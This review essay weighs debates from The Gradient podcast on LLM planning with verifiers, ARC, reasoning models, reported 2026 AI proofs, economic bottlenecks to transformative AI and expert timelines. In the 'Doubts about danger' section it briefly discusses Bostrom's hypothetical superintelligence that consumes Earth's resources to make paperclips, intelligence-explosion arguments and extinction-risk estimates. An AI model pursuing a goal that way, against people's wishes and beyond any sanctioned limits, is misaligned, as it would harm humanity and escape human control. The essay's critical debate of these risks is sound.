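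Kambhampati sees a role for LLMs in planning. They contain a great deal of information about what actions people take and what those actions do, and he considers them good at suggesting plans but bad at making sure the steps fit together. His remedy, LLM-Modulo, has an external verifier check each plan the LLM proposes.

In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 blocks problems that GPT-4 had failed and allowed it up to 15 rounds of feedback from a verifier. If GPT-4 started the problem in the table by picking up the orange block, for example, the verifier would report that the block wasn't clear, because the yellow one was on top of it, and a program would turn the report into a new prompt. GPT-4 solved 41 of the 50 problems, after an average of fewer than four rounds. With misleading names it solved only five of 50, so the feedback helped mainly when its guesses were already fairly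 good.

Kambhampati thinks the verifier has to be a program, because a person may give the answer away. He and Mitchell both cite Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans was reading the questioner's face, and failed when he couldn't see it or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Likewise, a user who keeps telling a chatbot to try again until the plan looks right is doing the checking, and perhaps much of the planning. When Kambhampati's group had LLMs check their own plans, the results got worse.

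La Malfa and colleagues give the conventional program a larger role. Their LLM writes a formal description of the problem, other programs help it correct the description, and a planner then solves the problem. This raised GPT-5.4 from 33% to 100% on renamed blocks problems but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which was already at 97%. For a model that good, the planner's main benefit is guaranteeing that the plan follows the rules, though the guarantee holds only if the LLM has described the problem correctly.

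Chollet's favoured method, program synthesis, also works by proposing and checking. To solve an ARC puzzle, a system would generate many short programs, keep those that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, and run the most promising on the test grid. In the puzzle with the red and blue squares, "move red three squares right" fails on the second example, so the system would discard it and keep "move red until it touches blue", which works on every example.

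The check is weaker than Kambhampati's, however. A blocks-world verifier has the complete rules, so any plan it accepts will work. An ARC solver has only a few examples, and more than one rule can fit them. For instance, "move red to the square beside blue that is nearest the middle of the row" would also fit both examples in the table. Chollet didn't expect the simplest program that fits the examples to be reliably the right one.

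According to its outline, The Gradient's *François Chollet* (2022) spends about 14 minutes on program synthesis and its difficulties. The outline for Mitchell's episode, two weeks later, lists a related method, probabilistic program induction, as "a promising approach to intelligence".

### Reasoning models and new proofs

Kambhampati's account of reasoning models builds on the same loop. The outline of The Gradient's *Subbarao Kambhampati* (2024) lists a segment of almost nine minutes on "compiling" slow, deliberate knowledge into fast, intuitive knowledge, seven months before o1-preview appeared. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) apply this idea to models such as DeepSeek-R1 in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, a verifier program marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This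 gradually builds the verifier's judgements into the model, a process they describe as "compiling reasoning into retrieval".

They also doubt that the text a model writes before its answer is a record of reasoning. They examined smaller models trained to imitate the steps of a known search procedure, so a program could check each step. Many of the steps were invalid, including when the final answer was right. If they are correct, the evidence about Gemini's disguised problems is weaker than it looks, because a model might recognise a kind of problem without writing that down.

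The compiling story plausibly describes the training, but it greatly broadens the term "retrieval". In 2023, calling a model's work retrieval implied that it would fail when the names in a problem changed. If the term now also covers a model that solves long, new problems with random names, it is no longer much use for predicting what a model can't do.

AI mathematics in 2026 stretches the term further. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, along with a version for Lean, a proof assistant. Scott Aaronson, Bashir's guest in 2023, described the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). He quoted Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that it introduces a completely new construction.

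The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long the logic problem 3-SAT must take to solve. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that its model had found the core algorithm with no human input, which makes a Clever Hans explanation unlikely.

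Kambhampati was right that the best way to trust such work is to have a separate program check it. But a checker can only accept or reject a proof that something else has found, and nobody had written these proofs down for a model to retrieve. He could say that the models recombined familiar ideas after many failed attempts. Mitchell raised a similar possibility about an earlier result, the solution of a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. She was happy to call the unexpected combination of ideas creative, but she wanted to know how many wrong approaches the model had tried and how it had recognised the right one. Human mathematicians also recombine ideas and try approaches that fail, so neither shows that a model isn't reasoning.

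Mathematics suits these methods unusually well, because a program can check a proof. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that most documented advances in reasoning models have come on problems with formal verifiers. Essays have no such verifier, and Kambhampati thinks that makes it easy to mistake an LLM for a good judge of them.

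## Timelines, risk and the case for scaling

No program can check whether a teacher has taught a class well or a manager has settled a dispute fairly, and work like this makes up a large part of the economy. Arjun Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Zhengdong Wang, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, think the work that AI can't speed up will determine how much AI changes economic growth. They argued this in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay that The Gradient published in June 2023, three months before the podcast interview.

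Ramani and Wang judge AI by its effect on the economy. Steam engines, electricity and computers changed daily life enormously, but the trend growth of output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. Transformative AI, as they define it, would push growth well above that rate, and growth might then keep accelerating. They don't rule this out, but they want strong evidence before expecting it.

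### One slow step

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI makes 90 hours of the work 100 times as fast but can't help with the other ten. The job now takes 10.9 hours, which is about nine times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would be only ten times as fast.

Ramani and Wang apply similar reasoning to an imaginary economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast but does nothing for construction, people still need as many buildings as before, because articles are a poor substitute for them. Buildings then take up a growing share of spending, and the economy might only double. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. It helps explain why televisions have become relatively cheap while healthcare and education have become relatively expensive.

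Invention also has slow steps. If a laboratory's AI can summarise every relevant paper in a second but a person still has to pipette fluids into test tubes, the pipetting limits how quickly the laboratory can make discoveries.

A limit on the total gain doesn't guarantee slow growth, however. At 3% a year, output would take 75 years to grow ninefold. If the same increase came within ten years, growth would average about 25% a year. So the argument also needs the slow part of the economy to be large, or AI to spread gradually, and most of the essay gives reasons to expect one or the other:

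- The technical reasons include robotics, which lagged far behind language models in 2023. Housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all need physical work. Experts also know many things that they have never written down, as anyone discovers who tries to cook a great dish from a recipe without having cooked before.
- Social barriers can hold up technology that already works. London pays its Underground drivers close to twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace them, at least in part, has existed for decades.
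- Some uses of AI may create work. A resident who dislikes a proposed building can get a 1,000-word objection from GPT-4 in five minutes, and then an official has to answer it. Customers may also pay more for some things because a person made them.

The essay is weakest on scaling. It put the cost of a tenfold increase in computing power at hundreds of billions of dollars. Mathers (2023) reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Interesting shallow round-up of reasons to be skeptical*, where the commenter Aaron Scher pointed out that the biggest training runs then cost only tens of millions. Wang replied that the larger figure assumed much faster training, over three months instead of two years, and added that even a hundredfold increase wouldn't guarantee the particular abilities needed for transformative growth.

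Scher also objected that it is much easier to show that several hurdles might exist than that AI must clear all of them. Wang answered that any real hurdle could hold back growth by itself. That is true only of things the economy can't do without or replace. For example, AI can transform drug design while train drivers keep their jobs, but a new drug still has to go through trials on people.

### Would the argument have ruled out steam?

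Past inventions also met reluctant institutions, missing skills and slower industries around them, but they spread anyway. Bashir's outline calls this the "proves too much" worry, and its next entry covers examples of barriers coming down. Ramani and Wang don't discuss the worry by name, but their essay contains a reply. They accept that great inventions transformed the world and think AI could do the same, but they doubt it will push growth beyond 3%, which neither steam nor electricity did.

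This reply works for electricity but not for the Industrial Revolution as a whole. Ramani and Wang acknowledge that growth was once close to zero. Someone using their method in 1750 would have found plenty of hurdles and no precedent for sustained growth, and would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution. The historical record is a sensible starting point for a forecast, but it can't show whether AI is another exception.

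Wang seems to have become more impressed with AI since. Dialectic's *AI's Reluctant Believer*, the introduction to a later podcast interview, mentions the "compute theory of everything" in his 2025 letter and his feeling, after five years in the field, that a wave of AI had crashed over him. Chad Jones, one of the economists whose growth model the essay uses, told Stanford GSB (2026) that he goes back and forth. Automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks this kind feels a little different.

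### Why confident forecasts fail

Melanie Mitchell wants to know why experts keep expecting too much. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. More recently, several car companies promised self-driving cars by 2020. She blames four fallacies:

1. *Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.* IBM described Watson, its quiz-playing system, as a first step towards a new era of computing. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards the moon.
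2. *Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.* Researchers at DeepMind called the board game Go one of the most challenging domains. Charades is much easier for people, but it requires acting, language and a sense of what others are thinking, and no AI system could play it in 2021.
3. *Human words describe what machines do.* In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested using "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that the program understood. The names of tests mislead people in the same way. After machines beat people on a limited "reading comprehension" test, headlines announced that computers were getting better at reading than humans.
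4. *Intelligence is all in the brain.* On this view, a computer as powerful as a brain needs only the right software. The deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton reasoned that the largest networks had billions of connections and the brain has trillions, so better hardware would close the gap. Mitchell thinks that human intelligence also depends on the body, emotions and social life.

These fallacies are a reason for forecasters to be less certain, but not a reason to predict a later date. People who misjudge which tasks are hard can underestimate progress as well as overestimate it. Mitchell herself listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines. Four years later, interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person.

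Her warning about narrow success is somewhat weaker now, because Watson and Deep Blue were each built for one task, while a single model can now write software, make plans and solve unfamiliar puzzles. Her point that complex mathematics is relatively easy for machines, but everyday perception and movement are not, has held up better. The proofs of 2026 fit that pattern, and they are little help in predicting when a robot will be able to tidy a child's bedroom.

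### Doubts about danger

People who doubt that AI will soon match human abilities often doubt that it is dangerous as well, but the second doubt needs its own argument, and Mitchell offers one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. Mitchell objects that such a machine would have superhuman intelligence without basic common sense, whereas in people, intelligence seems closely tied to emotions, desires and an understanding of the world. But her evidence comes from humans, and a machine could also understand that nobody wanted so many paperclips and still make them.

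Ramani and Wang argue that the hurdles to transforming the economy would also stand in the way of an uncontrollable AI, so bias and misuse are more pressing. In the comments on Mathers's post, Scher replied that someone could use AI for bioterrorism even if it hadn't yet caused much economic growth. Slow regulators and cautious firms may delay the spread of a useful product, but they don't delay a terrorist in the same way. Scher still thought that AI that could threaten humanity could probably transform the economy too.

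Chollet disputes how fast AI would improve under the singularity hypothesis. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that a mind's abilities depend heavily on its body, culture and tools, so a better brain can't achieve much alone. He pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet he thinks it advances at a roughly steady rate even as the number of scientists and their resources grow exponentially. The comparison gives his argument some support, although a company can copy an AI that does research far faster than a university can train a human researcher.

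In *What Worries Me About AI* (2018), he warned that companies and governments could use the algorithms that choose what people see online to manipulate them on a huge scale. His episode also covered longtermism, which neither essay discusses.

David Thorstad develops the argument about speed in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, one of the papers Bashir linked. Good ideas tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Chip companies, for example, kept improving their products at the same rate only by employing far more researchers. If each generation of AI is better at research but faces harder problems, AI progress needn't accelerate.

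Thorstad's criticism of longtermism would apply even if AI were very dangerous. Longtermists often argue that preventing extinction this century would save an enormous number of future people, so even a small reduction in the risk is extremely valuable. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues that such calculations leave out the dangers those people would face later. The following figures illustrate this. They assume a 10% risk of extinction this century and show how many centuries humanity would survive, on average, with and without that risk.

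| Risk in each later century | With this century's risk | Without this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 centuries | 10 centuries | 1 century |
| 0.01% | 9,000 centuries | 10,000 centuries | 1,000 centuries |

If the world stays as dangerous as it is now, making this century completely safe gains only one century on average. The gains are enormous only if risk is unusually high now and will later fall to a very low level, an idea longtermists call the time of perils. Some of them expect this partly because they think a safe superintelligence could protect humanity, so Thorstad's doubts about self-improving AI also count against their reply. The argument is a reason not to give the far future overwhelming weight, but even one extra century would include billions of lives, so there is still plenty of reason to prevent a catastrophe.

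Scott Aaronson's position is almost the opposite of a sceptic's. He used to doubt that researchers could make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because they had neither experiments nor clear mathematics to correct their mistakes. As language models improved, he decided that useful experiments had become possible, and in 2022 he began his leave at OpenAI. In his March 2023 blog post *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?*, he estimated a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, which is low but still a serious risk. He thought it about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity.

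### How Bashir set the sides against each other

The two sides mostly appeared in separate episodes, so listeners have to make much of the comparison themselves. But Bashir defended anti-longtermist arguments to Jeremie Harris, and he asked Ed Grefenstette, who then led machine learning at the AI company Cohere, about the "stochastic parrots" criticism and where scaling ends.

Bashir discussed these questions with several guests in the spring of 2024. In March, Venkatesh Rao argued that monolithic scaling, or building ever larger single models, would stall. In his summary of Thorstad's 2 May episode, Bashir promises an explanation of "why EA epistemics suck", meaning the way effective altruists form their beliefs, and adds that "it's a little more nuanced than that". A week later he interviewed Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst who publishes *Exponential View*. They began by questioning the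 word "exponential" and later spent about ten minutes on monolithic scaling and the investment behind it. Later that month, the philosopher Seth Lazar discussed why work on present harms doesn't always take resources away from work on future ones.

The annual reviews with Nathan Benaich cover both rapid progress and slow adoption. For the 2024 review, Bashir linked an interview called *There is no scaling wall* and an article called *Alchemy doesn't scale*. He also linked a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu on the macroeconomics of AI and a critique of it. The outline for January 2026 describes progress in writing, research and video as "momentous", but also refers to a "slow takeoff" consensus and human inertia.

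Bashir doesn't take a side in these notes. In the outline of his June 2024 interview with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, he followed an entry on "AGI millenarianism" with the disclaimer "I don't know what's going to happen with the world, either."

### The forecasts in 2026

Ramani and Wang most often heard the reply that AI would soon automate AI research and then solve everything else. They answered that many of the same hurdles apply to AI research. The evidence is now mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor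 in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Opus used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This is strong evidence against treating research judgement, such as choosing which experiments to run, as a lasting bottleneck, but a lab still has to pay for the chips and wait for the experiments to finish.

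AI adoption has been quick by some measures and gradual by others. Bashir's January notes cite figures from Ramp, a corporate card provider, showing that 44% of US businesses paid for AI, up from 5% in early 2023. Ramp's figures cover only its own customers' spending. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that the Census Bureau's broader survey found that a quarter of US businesses, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, use AI.

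The evidence on productivity is thinner. The same January notes cite a survey in which 92% of respondents reported productivity gains. But McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. Saving an hour on a report doesn't raise profit unless the firm cuts costs or sells more. Neither survey measures economy-wide growth, the test Ramani and Wang chose.

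Expert forecasts have changed less than advances in the technology might suggest. Mitchell cited surveys from 2016 and 2018 in which the typical researcher gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2060. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different question, which was when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047. Because the question covers every such occupation, the date depends on the one where AI takes longest to reach that level. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results.

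Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan have since published a version of the bottleneck view that concedes more to the optimists. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the dangers seriously too, and call society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence.

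In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan had earlier named two developments that would count against such a limit: skills learned in games carrying over to much more open-ended tasks, and truly convincing simulations of the world. Either would let AI get much of its practice without waiting for people and institutions. He also suggested that forecasters compare whole worldviews across many such signs, because questions with clear yes-or-no answers tend to be very narrow.
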